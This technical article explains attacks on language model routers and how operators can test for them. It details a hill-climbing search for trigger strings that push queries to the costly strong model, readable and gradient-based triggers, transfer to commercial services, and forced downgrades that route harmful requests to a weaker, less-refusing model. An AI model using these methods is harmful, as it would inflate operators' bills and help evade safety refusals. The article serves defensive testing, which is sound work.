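# Attacks on language model routers: forcing the costly or the weaker model, and how to test and defend against it

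## How a router chooses a model and what an attacker gains by changing the choice

A language model router is a component, usually a small classifier, that chooses which of several language models will answer a query before any of them has responded. Products use routers to save money, since many everyday queries are easy enough for a cheaper model. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) cost $1.25 from Claude 3 Haiku and $75 from Claude 3 Opus, two models from the same company. Routers usually choose between two models, a strong model that is capable and expensive and a weak model that is less capable and cheaper. The router's job is to keep the strong model for the queries that need it.

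Several firms sell routing as a service. A developer changes a few lines of code and sends queries to the routing company, which forwards each one to a model. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) names Unify, Martian and NotDiamond, and reports that Martian advertises savings of up to 98%. OpenAI also built a router into GPT-5 (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *RerouteGuard*).

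Measured savings are smaller and depend on the workload. Ong and colleagues calculated the share of queries that must go to GPT-4, with the rest going to the open model Mixtral 8x7B, to close half of the quality gap between the two. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, their best router needed to send 13% of queries to GPT-4, compared with 49% for random assignment. On MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), the best routers needed to send about 35% and 34%, compared with 50% for random assignment. Operators use routers to get this reduction in GPT-4 use, and an attacker who controls the routing can eliminate it.

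### A score, a threshold and a target share

Most routers work in two steps. A scoring function S turns the text of a query q into a number, the router's estimate that the query needs the strong model. A threshold τ then turns the number into a choice:

send q to the strong model if S(q) ≥ τ; otherwise send it to the weak model.

In RouteLLM, the score is the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's in a side-by-side comparison. Raising the threshold sends fewer queries to the strong model, which saves money but lowers quality. The score depends only on the query's text, so whoever writes the query has some influence over the cost.

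To calibrate the threshold τ, the operator collects queries that resemble the expected traffic, computes the score of each, and sets τ so that a chosen fraction of the scores lies above it. If the budget allows half of all queries to go to the strong model, τ is the median score. The strong-model share is the fraction of queries that actually go to the strong model.

A calibrated threshold gives the intended share only while the traffic resembles the calibration sample. Shafran and colleagues aimed to send 50% of queries to the strong model on four routers and three benchmarks, which took twelve separate thresholds. For MMLU and GSM8K they calibrated on 1,000 other questions from the same benchmark, and the share on the test questions landed between 43% and 56%. For MT-Bench they calibrated on queries from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors question two anonymous models and vote for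 the better answer, and the share was between 57% and 81%. When they applied the Chatbot Arena threshold to MMLU and GSM8K, about 98% of the questions went to the strong model, even without an attack, because exam questions and maths problems score higher than chat.

Zhang and colleagues used each test set's own median score as the threshold, so that 50% of its queries went to the strong model. For one router, the median was 0.113 on MT-Bench and 0.336 on GSM8K, so a threshold that splits the MT-Bench chat questions in half would send well over half of the GSM8K maths problems to the strong model. The operator of a live product can't use this method, because the threshold has to be set from past traffic. Anyone testing such a product should first measure the share of unmodified test queries that goes to the strong model. Otherwise, they may mistake an ordinary change in that share for a successful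 attack, or fail to notice a real one.

### Four ways to compute the score

Ong and colleagues released four routers with code and trained parameters, and much of the research on attacks targets them. All four learn from the same kind of data. Ong and colleagues took 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, sorted the competing models into ten tiers by strength, and treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. They then added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. The public casts the Chatbot Arena votes, so outsiders supply part of the training data.

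Similarity-weighted ranking involves no training in advance. The router converts the incoming query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and compares it with the embedding of every query in the vote data. It gives more weight to votes on similar queries, then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the weighted votes. This model is a standard way to infer the strength of contestants from their pairwise contests, and the fitted strengths give the probability that the strong model wins. The router is slow because it repeats the fit for every query. It handled 2.9 requests a second in the paper's measurements.

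Matrix factorization comes from recommender systems, where it predicts which films a viewer will like. The router uses it to learn a vector for each model, then combines that vector with the query's embedding to get δ(M, q), an estimate of how well model M answers query q. The score is σ(δ(strong, q) − δ(weak, q)), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This router handled 155 requests a second.

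The BERT classifier is a small text-classification network, retrained on the vote data, that outputs the probabilities that the strong model wins, the weak model wins, or they tie. Published descriptions disagree about how the tie probability is used. Zhang and colleagues use only the strong model's probability of winning as the score, while Shafran and colleagues describe comparing the weak model's probability of winning with the combined probability of a strong-model win or a tie.

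The fourth router is itself a language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task. Three papers describe its output differently. Ong and colleagues write that it predicts one of the comparison outcomes as its next token, and that the score comes from the probabilities of those tokens. Shafran and colleagues, who used the released version, write that it rates from 1 to 5 how much an AI would struggle with the query. Zhang and colleagues write that it rates from 1 to 5 the quality to expect from the weak model, and that the score is the probability of a rating below 4. A tester reproducing a published attack on this router should read the code before trusting any of these descriptions.

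*Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) groups router designs by how much they learn. It calls similarity-weighted ranking "training-free" and matrix factorization "parametric", and puts routers built on neural networks in a separate group.

All four routers try to estimate difficulty from a text that may only look difficult. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) collected tasks that a weak model does as well as a strong one, such as one-step arithmetic, beginners' programming exercises and simple translation requests. A router that measured difficulty would send nearly all of them to the weak model. The matrix factorization router sent at least 99.8% of each set to GPT-4o, the BERT classifier at least 93%, and the fine-tuned language model at least 92%. Two commercial routers on Amazon Bedrock did better, sending between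 7% and 80% to the stronger model depending on the task.

Kassem and colleagues conclude that these routers judge difficulty by category, so a query that looks like code or mathematics counts as hard. Calibration may explain some of the effect, since Shafran and colleagues found that a threshold calibrated on chat data sent nearly all maths problems to the strong model. Either way, surface features strongly affect the score, and an attacker can easily add them to a query.

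### Routers and cascades

A cascade makes this choice after a model has answered. In the cascades that *Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes, the weak model answers first, and the system passes the query to the strong model if the weak model's output is unconfident. FrugalGPT, an early cascade, tries models in order of price until a separate check accepts an answer. In AutoMix, the small model checks its own answer before the system decides whether to pass the query on.

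A cascade runs the weak model on every query and the strong model as well on the hard ones, so on those queries the operator pays for both and the user waits for both. With a router, each query costs one answer plus the cost of running the router. Ong and colleagues put that running cost at no more than 0.4% of the cost of generating the answer with GPT-4, even for their most expensive router.

Routers and cascades also fail differently. An attacker fools a router by shifting the score of a classifier whose only input is the query, but fools a cascade by lowering the weak model's confidence in its answer or by making it give a bad answer with high confidence. A text that fools one may not fool the other, so passing a router test is little evidence that a cascade is safe, and a product that combines the two needs both tests.

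"Routing" also refers to how a mixture-of-experts model chooses among its components for each token, but that choice happens inside a single model with a single price.

### Control plane integrity

Shafran and colleagues borrow the term "control plane" from networking for any machinery that decides which models process an input. Control plane integrity is the property that users' inputs cannot subvert the system's intended use of its models. To make this testable, they write the intended use as a policy, a yes-or-no condition on the record of which query went to which model. Their example for a router that controls costs is

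(queries sent to the strong model) ÷ (all queries) ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.5, the condition holds as long as at most half of the queries reach the strong model. An attacker succeeds by submitting inputs that push that share above half.

The definition has an easy and a hard version. In an unconstrained attack, the attacker may submit anything, including nonsense, as long as it breaks the policy. In an input adaptation attack, the attacker starts with queries that have a purpose and must alter them so that the router sends them to a different model, while the answers stay close to what the strong model would have given anyway. Attackers usually do this by adding a trigger, which is text meant to change the router's decision. Shafran and colleagues call it a "confounder gadget". The most convenient triggers are universal, meaning the attacker finds one and puts it in front of every query.

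When an attacker makes a router choose a stronger model, the final answer may be right, and may even be better than it would have been, so checks on answer quality will not detect the attack. In an adversarial example, by contrast, a small change to the input makes a classifier give the wrong output.

The example policy is a good starting point but isn't enough for a real product. It limits the strong model's share of all traffic, so it can miss a single abuser. Suppose that share is 43%, and one customer who sends 1% of the queries gets all of them answered by the strong model. The total rises to less than 44%, and the condition still holds. The policy also sets only an upper limit, so an attacker who forces every query to the weak model satisfies it while ruining the product. It can also be broken with no attacker present, as with the 98% share that Shafran and colleagues got from a badly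 matched threshold. Anyone judging a product's tests should ask which condition they checked, over whose queries, and whether any condition covers queries that must not go to the weak model.

### What the attacker wants

The simplest motive is to run up someone else's bill. Shafran and colleagues call this cost inflation and compare it to a denial-of-service attack. The victim is a developer who budgeted for the router to keep most queries cheap. The attacker has no interest in the answers, so it does not matter if the trigger makes them worse.

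An attacker can profit from forcing the strong model through arbitrage. Suppose an application charges its users X per query, while buying the same query directly from the strong model costs Y, which is more than X. The application can afford this price only because most queries go to the weak model. A user who can force the strong model therefore saves Y − X on each query. This attacker needs good answers, so a trigger that makes them worse defeats the purpose.

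An application that charges a fixed price per token can lose money if its router sends too many queries to the strong model. Ong and colleagues estimated the average price of GPT-4 at $24.70 per million tokens and that of Mixtral at $0.24. Suppose an application pays those prices, charges $15 per million tokens, and receives queries of about equal length. It earns about $4.20 per million tokens when GPT-4 handles 43% of queries, breaks even at about 60%, and loses money above that.

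An attacker with either motive would use cost escalation, which makes the router send simple queries to the strong model. A forced downgrade does the opposite, sending the weak model a query that would have gone to the strong one. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two reasons to force a downgrade. One, which they call quality hijacking, is to give the victim worse answers. Users have no reason to do that to themselves, so the attacker must be someone else who can alter their queries.

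In a safety bypass, the attacker is a user who wants a harmful request to reach a model that refuses less. Whether that takes any effort depends on the router. Kassem and colleagues ran harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, through the RouteLLM routers without attacking the routing. Only 4% went to the strong model under matrix factorization, 8% under the BERT classifier and 48% under the fine-tuned language model. The weak model, Mistral-7B, complied with every request, while GPT-4o refused all those that came without a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals). The test used only 50 requests and a weak model with hardly any safeguards, so the gap between the models is about as large as it can be. Still, a tester has to measure where harmful requests go by default before testing whether an attacker can redirect them.

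### Who can touch the query, and what they can see

The most obvious attacker is the user. Chatbots, coding assistants and writing tools all paste the user's text into a longer prompt, and Shafran and colleagues assume only that the attacker controls some part of that prompt. In their MMLU and GSM8K tests, the application's formatting instructions came first, followed by the trigger and then the question. By the same logic, the author of any outside text that an application pastes into its prompts, such as a document or a web page, would also control part of them.

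In Zhang and colleagues' account, the attacker in both cost escalation and quality hijacking is a middleman who intercepts an innocent user's query and adds the trigger. Many developers reach models through a gateway whose operator is in this position. Such a gateway is also called an "LLM API router", although it may only pass requests to one of several providers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the gateway ends the client's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so its operator handles everything in plain text. The operator can read prompts, credentials and tool calls and can rewrite the answers, according to *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*.

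A middleman who can rewrite responses doesn't need to trick the router into choosing a weaker model. Routing attacks by a middleman matter mostly when the aim is to raise the victim's bill while the answers stay normal, or when the middleman can insert text into requests but can't alter the responses. For most products, the user is the first attacker to test for.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the router's parameters, a gray-box attacker can read its scores, and a black-box attacker sees at most its decisions. Papers use these labels loosely, so the same one can cover very different amounts of access. *Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), whose method is called R2A, adds another variant, so it helps to compare the terms by what the attacker can observe.

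| What the attacker observes | Shafran and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and gradients | white-box | white-box | white-box | not assumed |
| Scores | white-box | no separate setting | gray-box | not assumed |
| The chosen model only | no separate setting | no separate setting | no separate setting | black-box |
| Nothing about the target | black-box | black-box | box-free | case of GPT-5 |

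Shafran and colleagues assume an attacker with full knowledge of the router, but their search for a trigger uses only the router's scores, which is why Zhang and colleagues classify the same attack as gray-box. Shafran and colleagues also consider a black-box attacker who never contacts the target router. This attacker optimizes a trigger on a surrogate router they own and hopes it also works on the target.

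The black-box attacker of Tang and colleagues has more access, with up to 120 queries to the target and the ability to see which model answered each. They argue that this is realistic because commercial services usually disclose the chosen model so that customers can check their bills. GPT-5 does not disclose its routing decisions, so they reused a trigger from another service to attack it. The earlier method of Shafran and colleagues needs no gradients and includes a transfer setting, so Tang and colleagues overstate its requirements when they describe it as dependent on gradients or a known architecture.

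Which row of the table applies to a product depends on what it reveals. If it runs an open-source router with published parameters, white-box access is the realistic assumption. If an interface or log exposes the router's score, the attacker has gray-box access. If the reply names the model, the attacker can collect routing decisions, and 120 of them cost very little.

### What to measure

Three numbers describe what a trigger does to a router. The strong-model share is the fraction of all queries that go to the strong model, measured with and without the trigger. The upgrade rate is the share of weak-routed queries that the trigger moves to the strong model. The downgrade rate is the share of strong-routed queries that it moves to the weak one. If S is the share before the attack, u the upgrade rate and d the downgrade rate, the share afterwards is

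S′ = S × (1 − d) + (1 − S) × u.

Shafran and colleagues report that, on MMLU, similarity-weighted ranking sent 43% of the unmodified questions to the strong model and 57% to the weak one. Putting the trigger in front of the questions moved 90% of the weak model's share, or about 51% of all questions, to the strong model and moved none the other way. This raised the strong model's share to about 94%.

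Papers call such a result the "attack success rate" but define it differently. Zhang and colleagues divide the number of queries that changed model by the number that could have changed, which gives 90% for this attack. Tang and colleagues count every query that ends up at a strong model, including those that would have gone there anyway, which would give 94%. Lin and colleagues optimize their triggers to increase the share of a set of simple questions that reaches the strong model. This share equals the upgrade rate only if the router would have sent all of those questions to the weak model without the trigger.

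A four-point gap looks harmless, but it grows with the share of queries that went to a strong model before the attack. GraphRouter, one of the open-source routers that Tang and colleagues tested, already sent every GSM8K problem to a strong model. Their attack and every rival method therefore score 100% there, although there were no queries left to upgrade. Beside each score, Tang and colleagues report the result without an attack and the increase, which lets a reader calculate the upgrade rate. When no query moves to a weaker model, the rate is (S′ − S) ÷ (1 − S), where S and S′ are the shares sent to a strong model before and after the attack.

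The definition of success that Zhang and colleagues use also has a flaw, because it counts only the queries that move in the intended direction. In one test, they tried to push GSM8K problems down to the weak model on the router built from Llama 3. The white-box trigger moved down 8.6% of the problems that had gone to the strong model, which counts as a small success by their measure. But the weak model's share of all problems fell from 50% to 47.8%, so more problems had moved up than down, the opposite of the attack's aim. They also report the resulting share, as the "target model selection rate", and readers need both figures to see that the attack backfired.

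Safety research also uses "attack success rate" to mean the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. Kassem and colleagues, for example, report a rate of 100% for Mistral-7B, meaning it gave a harmful answer to every harmful request. "Jailbreak success rate" is a clearer name for this measure. A trigger can move most harmful queries to the weak model and leave this rate almost unchanged, for instance when the weak model refuses as reliably as the strong one.

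Some papers also report how far the trigger moves the average score, but this number is not comparable across routers. Using triggers from the same method on GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues raised the average score of the matrix factorization router by 87 percentage points and that of similarity-weighted ranking by only 1.6, but the upgrade rates were 99% and 90%. The scores of similarity-weighted ranking are so close together that a small increase moves most queries over the threshold. Monitoring for unusually high scores would therefore detect the attack on the matrix factorization router but miss it on similarity-weighted ranking.

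At the GPT-4 and Mixtral prices above, and with queries of equal length, raising GPT-4's share of queries from 43% to 94% raises the average cost per million tokens from about $10.80 to $23.20. The application that charged $15 per million tokens and earned $4.20 now loses about $8.20. The same upgrade rate would cause a much smaller loss with two models closer in price, so a test report that gives only the rate leaves out the financial effect.

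Finally, the published rates rest on small samples. Shafran and colleagues averaged the MMLU result over ten triggers but used only 100 questions, of which the router originally sent 57 to the weak model. Their margin of ±1 point covers only the variation between triggers. The choice of questions could add a standard error of up to about 4 points, given 57 questions and a rate of 90%. A team that tests on its own traffic can reduce that to about 1.3 points with 500 queries that its router normally sends to the weak model.

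## Testing a router whose scores can be read

A company that runs a router can read its scores, so its testers can run the strongest published attacks even if an outsider couldn't. Shafran and colleagues designed the attack that later researchers use as a baseline, and it needs only the router's scores.

### The search for a trigger

The search looks for a short string of tokens that gets the highest possible score from the router. In the main experiments, the string has ten tokens. The search goes as follows:

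1. Fill all ten positions with the same token. It doesn't matter which one.
2. Pick one position at random.
3. Make 32 variants of the string, each with a randomly drawn token in that position.
4. Score the variants and the current string, and keep whichever scores highest.
5. Return to step 2. Stop after 100 rounds, or sooner if 25 rounds pass without a change.

This is a form of hill climbing. The current string is always among the candidates, so the score never falls. A full run scores at most 3,200 variants, and the average run ended after 58 rounds, or about 1,900 variants. The search doesn't use the threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold can stop as soon as the score passes it, while one who doesn't can keep searching to gain a margin.

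The basic search finds a trigger c for a single query q by maximizing S(c‖q), the score of the trigger followed by the query. Repeating this for every query takes a long time, so Shafran and colleagues also ran the search on an empty query, maximizing S(c), the score of the trigger alone. They then put the resulting trigger in front of every query, including those that would have gone to the strong model anyway, because the attacker can't tell which those are.

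Shafran and colleagues found that, on some routers, adding a query to a high-scoring trigger often lowered the score, so that S(c‖q) was less than S(c). This shortcut still works when S(c‖q) reaches the threshold, so a trigger that scores very high on its own leaves room for the query to lower the score.

### Results on four open routers

Shafran and colleagues attacked the four RouteLLM routers, whose thresholds were calibrated to send about half of the queries to the strong model. They made ten triggers for each router and tested each trigger on 72 MT-Bench questions, 100 MMLU questions and 100 GSM8K problems. None of these questions was used to train or calibrate the routers.

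On a machine with one A40 graphics card, finding a trigger took about 31 minutes for similarity-weighted ranking, 9 minutes for matrix factorization and 6 minutes for the fine-tuned language model. Shafran and colleagues also report 9 minutes for the BERT classifier, but at their figure of 0.8 seconds per round, 100 rounds would take only 80 seconds. Each run produces a different trigger that works about as well as the others, so a blocklist of known triggers would protect a router only until the attacker ran the search again.

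The table gives the upgrade rates in percent. As a control, it includes strings of ten random tokens with no search behind them.

| Router | MT-Bench, search | MT-Bench, random | MMLU, search | MMLU, random | GSM8K, search | GSM8K, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 100 | 97 | 90 | 49 | 98 | 58 |
| Matrix factorization | 100 | 33 | 78 | 6 | 100 | 34 |
| BERT classifier | 100 | 62 | 100 | 14 | 100 | 37 |
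| Fine-tuned language model | 73 | 38 | 95 | 68 | 94 | 41 |

The triggers found by the search moved between 73% and 100% of the queries that had gone to the weak model to the strong one, and moved none from the strong model to the weak one. The strong model's share of queries rose to between 88% and 100%. The lowest result came from the fine-tuned language model on MT-Bench, where the share rose from 57% to 88%.

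With the fine-tuned language model as router, adding ten random tokens moved 68% of the weak-routed MMLU questions to the strong model, compared with only 6% for matrix factorization. The 97% for similarity-weighted ranking on MT-Bench rests on about 14 questions, because that router had already sent 81% of the questions to the strong model. A tester should run random strings first, because they need no search and no access to scores. If they move most queries, even a careless attacker could exploit the router.

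These routers date from 2024, and the models they route to date from 2023 and 2024. Newer answering models would not change the upgrade rates, because the router's only input is the text of the query. A newer router could raise or lower them, so a product that uses one needs its own test.

### What happens to the answers

Shafran and colleagues tested whether the triggers make the answers worse by measuring accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K and having GPT-4o score the MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10. To save money, they used Llama 3.1 8B as the strong model and a compressed version of Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one.

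The triggers changed the average MT-Bench score by no more than 0.1. MMLU accuracy changed by −1 to +5 points, depending on the router. GSM8K accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67%.

Shafran and colleagues attribute the GSM8K rise to the gap between the two models. The strong model solved 57% of these problems and the weak one 33%, while on MMLU the two scored 66% and 64%, which left almost nothing to gain. If a trigger changes the choice of model and has no effect on the answer itself, the accuracy of the whole system should be

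accuracy = S′ × (strong model's accuracy) + (1 − S′) × (weak model's accuracy),

where S′ is the strong-model share after the attack. On GSM8K, this gives 45% when half of the problems go to the strong model and 57% when all of them do. The measured accuracy after the attack was 6 to 10 points higher than the formula allows, so the gap explains only part of the rise. Chance may explain some of the rest, since a sample of 100 problems has a standard error of about 5 points.

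The measurements of Zhang and colleagues fit the formula much better. They used GPT-4o as the strong model, which scored 58 on their 100 GSM8K problems, and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one, which scored 14. In all nine combinations of router and attack they report on GSM8K, the system's score is within one point of the formula's prediction. For the fine-tuned language model router, for example, the formula predicts a score of 54.9 from a strong-model share of 92.9%, which matches their measurement. This is good evidence that the triggers barely affect the answers, at least on short maths problems.

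The attacker gains more when the gap between the models is wider. When Shafran and colleagues used GPT-4 as the strong model, with three triggers for each router, accuracy rose from 62–68% to 85–90% on GSM8K and from about 76% to 81–84% on MMLU.

In some answers, the model remarked that the trigger looked like a jumble of characters, then answered the question anyway. Shafran and colleagues saw very few refusals. A product team can search its logs for such remarks, but most answers contained none, so their absence doesn't rule out an attack.

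### Length, position and effort

Ten tokens is close to the minimum. With five, the search could not change the score enough to make progress. Longer triggers worked better, especially on routers other than the one that the attacker had searched on:

| Tokens in the trigger | Average upgrade rate on the same router | Average upgrade rate on other routers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.9% | 70.2% |
| 20 | 95.8% | 81.3% |
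| 50 | 98.2% | 84.2% |

A test that uses only ten-token triggers understates what an attacker could do, although Shafran and colleagues warn that very long triggers might harm the answers.

Shafran and colleagues drew replacement tokens uniformly from the router's vocabulary. When they instead drew tokens according to how often they occur in ordinary text, the upgrade rate for matrix factorization on MMLU fell from 78% to 41%, and most other rates fell by less. They suspect that uniform sampling confuses the router more because it produces less natural text.

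Putting the trigger after the query worked about as well as putting it in front on MT-Bench and GSM8K, but less well on MMLU, where the upgrade rate for the matrix factorization router fell from 78% to 63%. When Shafran and colleagues moved the application's formatting instructions from before the trigger to between the trigger and the question, the average upgrade rate fell from 98% to 91% on GSM8K and from 91% to 89% on MMLU. Both drops are small, but a tester should still insert triggers exactly where the product inserts the user's text, and score the complete prompt if the router receives all of it.

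An attacker can also run the search separately for each query. This raised the upgrade rate to 100% in eleven of the twelve combinations of router and benchmark, and to 96% in the other. But the search takes minutes of GPU time per query. Ong and colleagues estimated GPT-4's average price at about 2.5 cents per thousand tokens, so an attacker looking for cheap answers would have little reason to do this. The search is more useful to a tester, who can run it on the queries that a universal trigger failed to upgrade and see whether any of them also resist a separate search.

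### Triggers found on another router

An attacker who can't read the target's scores can run the search on a surrogate router instead. Shafran and colleagues tried all twelve surrogate-target pairings of the four routers. The average upgrade rate was 73% on GSM8K and 57% on MMLU. An average of 1.2% of queries moved from the strong model to the weak one.

Upgrade rates varied widely between pairs of surrogate and target routers. On MMLU, triggers from matrix factorization upgraded 82% of the questions that similarity-weighted ranking had sent to the weak model, moving them to the strong one. Triggers from the BERT classifier upgraded only 16% of the questions that matrix factorization had sent to the weak model. Matrix factorization was the hardest target on this benchmark, with an average upgrade rate of 34% over the three surrogates, and also the best surrogate, with an average of 71% over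 the three targets.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the exercise on GSM8K and likewise found that triggers from matrix factorization and similarity-weighted ranking transferred well, except to the fine-tuned language model. That router had been the easiest target on MMLU in Shafran and colleagues' tests, so neither result is much of a guide to how it would behave on a product's own traffic.

These figures probably overstate what an attacker would achieve against a private router. All four RouteLLM routers learned from the same Chatbot Arena votes, and Shafran and colleagues assume a surrogate whose training data resembles the target's. The triggers may transfer less well to a router that a company trained on its own data. Shafran and colleagues also tried these triggers on commercial routers, with much more uneven results. Tang and colleagues later combined several surrogates to attack such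 routers.

On the open routers, hiding the scores from the attacker lowered the average upgrade rate from 94% to 70% with ten-token triggers, and from 98% to 84% with fifty-token triggers. Hiding the scores is worthwhile because it takes the operator almost no effort, but most attacks would probably still succeed if it were the only defense.

### Triggers from gradients and from hard queries

Lin and colleagues made triggers in two other ways. One uses the router's gradients, so it requires access to the parameters. The router turns each token into a vector, and the attacker can use the gradient of the score with respect to that vector to estimate how much each possible replacement token would raise the score, then try the most promising replacements instead of random ones. Lin and colleagues started from a random string and optimized it on a set of simple questions, so their trigger, unlike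 the one from the empty query, depends on the kind of question in that set.

They tested this only on the fine-tuned language model. With the trigger, 76.5% of the simple test questions went to the strong model, according to their results table (their introduction gives 72.8%), and the average score rose by 53 percentage points. They don't report how many of these questions went to the strong model without the trigger, so the upgrade rate could be lower.

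Their other method produces a human-readable trigger. They ran several routers locally, scored a large set of queries with each, and averaged the scores, giving more weight to more accurate routers. They noticed that the highest-scoring queries tend to be long and formatted like formal task descriptions. They gave these queries to GPT-4o and asked it to write a trigger with the same features. The resulting triggers are instructions to analyze the text, change its form, or perform a series of step-by-step operations on it. They are supposed to preserve the meaning of the user's question.

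With these triggers, the fine-tuned language model router sent 69% of the simple questions to the strong model, the matrix factorization router sent 37%, and the similarity-weighted ranking router sent 30%. Lin and colleagues conclude that closed routers are vulnerable too, since the attack needs no access to the target. But all three routers they tested are open.

### The three attacks side by side

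Zhang and colleagues tested the score-based search, the gradient attack and the readable triggers on the same four routers, using ten triggers per method. The table shows the upgrade rates on GSM8K.

| Router | Search on scores | Gradient | Readable trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 98.6% | not run | 90.4% |
| Matrix factorization | 99.2% | not run | 62.8% |
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 89.6% | not run | 79.4% |
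| Fine-tuned language model | 85.8% | 69.2% | 41.0% |

The search did best on every router. Its rates are somewhat below those Shafran and colleagues reported for similarity-weighted ranking (98%) and the fine-tuned language model (94%), but a second team reproduced most of the effect with its own thresholds. On the other two benchmarks, the search also exceeded 85% in most cases, though it stayed under 70% against matrix factorization on MMLU.

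The gradient attack has the most access to the router, but it did only about as well as the search on MMLU and MT-Bench, and worse on the maths problems in GSM8K. A tester who has only the scores therefore loses little by skipping it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker GSM8K result to the attack's training questions, which were open-ended queries from real users. A tester who does use the gradient attack should optimize it on questions from the product's own traffic.

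Zhang and colleagues call the setting for the readable triggers "box-free", meaning that the attacker knows nothing about the router. But the method needs routers to pick out high-scoring queries, and the researchers used the same four routers that they then attacked. The results therefore apply to an attacker who has already seen the target's scores on many queries. An attacker with different routers would probably do worse.

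Lin and colleagues found the fine-tuned language model the easiest of the three shared routers to move and similarity-weighted ranking the hardest. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse order when they tested readable triggers on GSM8K. The two groups used different questions, thresholds and definitions of success, any of which could have reversed the order.

This undermines one of Lin and colleagues' main conclusions, that routers without trained parameters resist attacks best and more complex designs are weaker. The conclusion may hold for poisoned training data, but the evidence is mixed at best for triggers added to queries. In their main experiments, Shafran and colleagues searched for triggers using similarity-weighted ranking's own scores, and on each of the three benchmarks the triggers moved at least 90% of the queries it had sent to the weak model to the strong one. They also see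 no reason to expect a router built on hand-written rules to do better, although they didn't test one. A vendor's claim that its type of router is inherently robust should carry little weight without measurements on the buyer's kind of traffic.

### Where the triggered queries land

Zhang and colleagues also looked inside the fine-tuned language model to see why the triggers work. From a set of 38,547 questions from real users, they picked 1,129 simple ones, which consistently scored below the threshold, and 1,156 hard ones, which consistently scored above it. They put triggers in front of both groups and recorded the numbers in the router's last layer, from which it computes its output. They plotted these lists of numbers in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

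The queries with triggers formed a compact cluster, well apart from the ordinary simple queries and closer to the ordinary hard ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the router rates a query with a trigger about as difficult as a hard query.

Part of this finding follows from the attack's success, because the router computes its score from the last layer and a trigger that raises the score has to move queries towards the region where the hard ones lie. The compactness of the cluster is more informative because it suggests that the trigger outweighs the query that follows it. That would explain how a trigger optimized on an empty query can work on nearly all queries. A filter could also look for this cluster. However, the evidence is a plot for a single router, and the other three compute their scores quite differently.

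### Why telling the router that a query is hard usually fails

The most obvious attack is to write in plain English that the query is complex and needs the best model. Shafran and colleagues tried four such instructions, two of their own and one each from Gemini and GPT-4o, and concluded that the method works poorly in most cases. But when Zhang and colleagues tested Lin and colleagues' plain-English triggers on GSM8K, the triggers reached upgrade rates of 41% to 90%.

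The detailed results of Shafran and colleagues largely resolve this. On the matrix factorization router, none of the four instructions upgraded any queries, and on GSM8K each one moved every strong-routed problem to the weak model. On the BERT classifier, the four upgrade rates on GSM8K were 0%, 0%, 16% and 98%. The instruction that reached 98% also reached 100% on MT-Bench and MMLU. All four carried the same message, so the message can't explain the difference.

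This makes sense because three of the routers have no mechanism for following an instruction. The fine-tuned language model could conceivably follow one, but the instructions upgraded at most 9% of GSM8K problems on it. For all four routers, the score depends on whether the text resembles high-scoring queries. Kassem and colleagues found the same pattern without an attack, when the fine-tuned language model sent every question in a set of simple maths problems to the strong model but only 55% of MT-Bench's writing tasks.

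The readable triggers of Lin and colleagues imitate the form of high-scoring queries and needn't mention difficulty. They were selected using the routers' own scores, while the four instructions were guesses. The triggers are also long, adding about 250 characters to each query in Zhang and colleagues' measurements, compared with about 47 for the token strings from the search. Neither group tested the other's texts in its own set-up, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from length, format or selection by score.

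A tester who tries one or two sentences claiming that a query is difficult and sees no effect has therefore learned very little. It is better to have a language model write several dozen readable prefixes in different formats, then score them all on a sample of real queries and keep the best few for the full test. The tester should count movement in both directions, since a prefix that fails to push queries up may push them down, as all four instructions did on the matrix factorization router.

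## Testing a commercial router from its visible decisions

A company that buys routing as a service can't read the router's scores. Its testers usually see what an attacker sees, the name of the model that answered each query. Shafran and colleagues tested four such services in late 2024: Unify, OpenRouter, NotDiamond and Martian. They reused 40 triggers they had found by searching on the four RouteLLM routers, ten from each, and put each trigger in front of the 72 MT-Bench questions. The results are out of date because the models on offer have changed, but they show how differently the same triggers can act on different services.

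### Four services in late 2024

Unify let a customer list the models to choose from and set weights for quality, cost and two measures of speed. The cost and speed figures were fixed in advance, so only the quality estimate, which came from a neural network, depended on the query. Shafran and colleagues gave it a choice of GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x7B and adjusted the weights until 49% of the questions went to GPT-4o. Triggers from each of the four open routers then moved, on average, between 79% and 91% of the other questions to GPT-4o, and moved none from GPT-4o to Mixtral. The cost of answering all 72 questions rose from $0.13 to between $0.21 and $0.23, or about 1.7 times the original cost.

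OpenRouter chose among Llama 3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It sent 96% of the unmodified questions to Llama, 4% to GPT-4o and none to Claude. Each trigger either moved every question to GPT-4o or had no effect. Nine of the 40 worked, including four of the ten from similarity-weighted ranking and none of those from the BERT classifier. With a working trigger, the cost of the 72 questions rose more than eightfold, from $0.03 to $0.25. Shafran and colleagues couldn't explain the pattern, because OpenRouter didn't document how its router worked.

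An average over the 40 triggers would hide how well the best ones work. Each trigger worked either completely or not at all, and the reply named the model, so one question was enough to test a trigger. An attacker picking from the 40 at random would have found one that worked after about four tries. A test report should give the result for the best trigger as well as the mean. The tester should choose that trigger on one set of queries and measure it on another, because otherwise luck will inflate the result.

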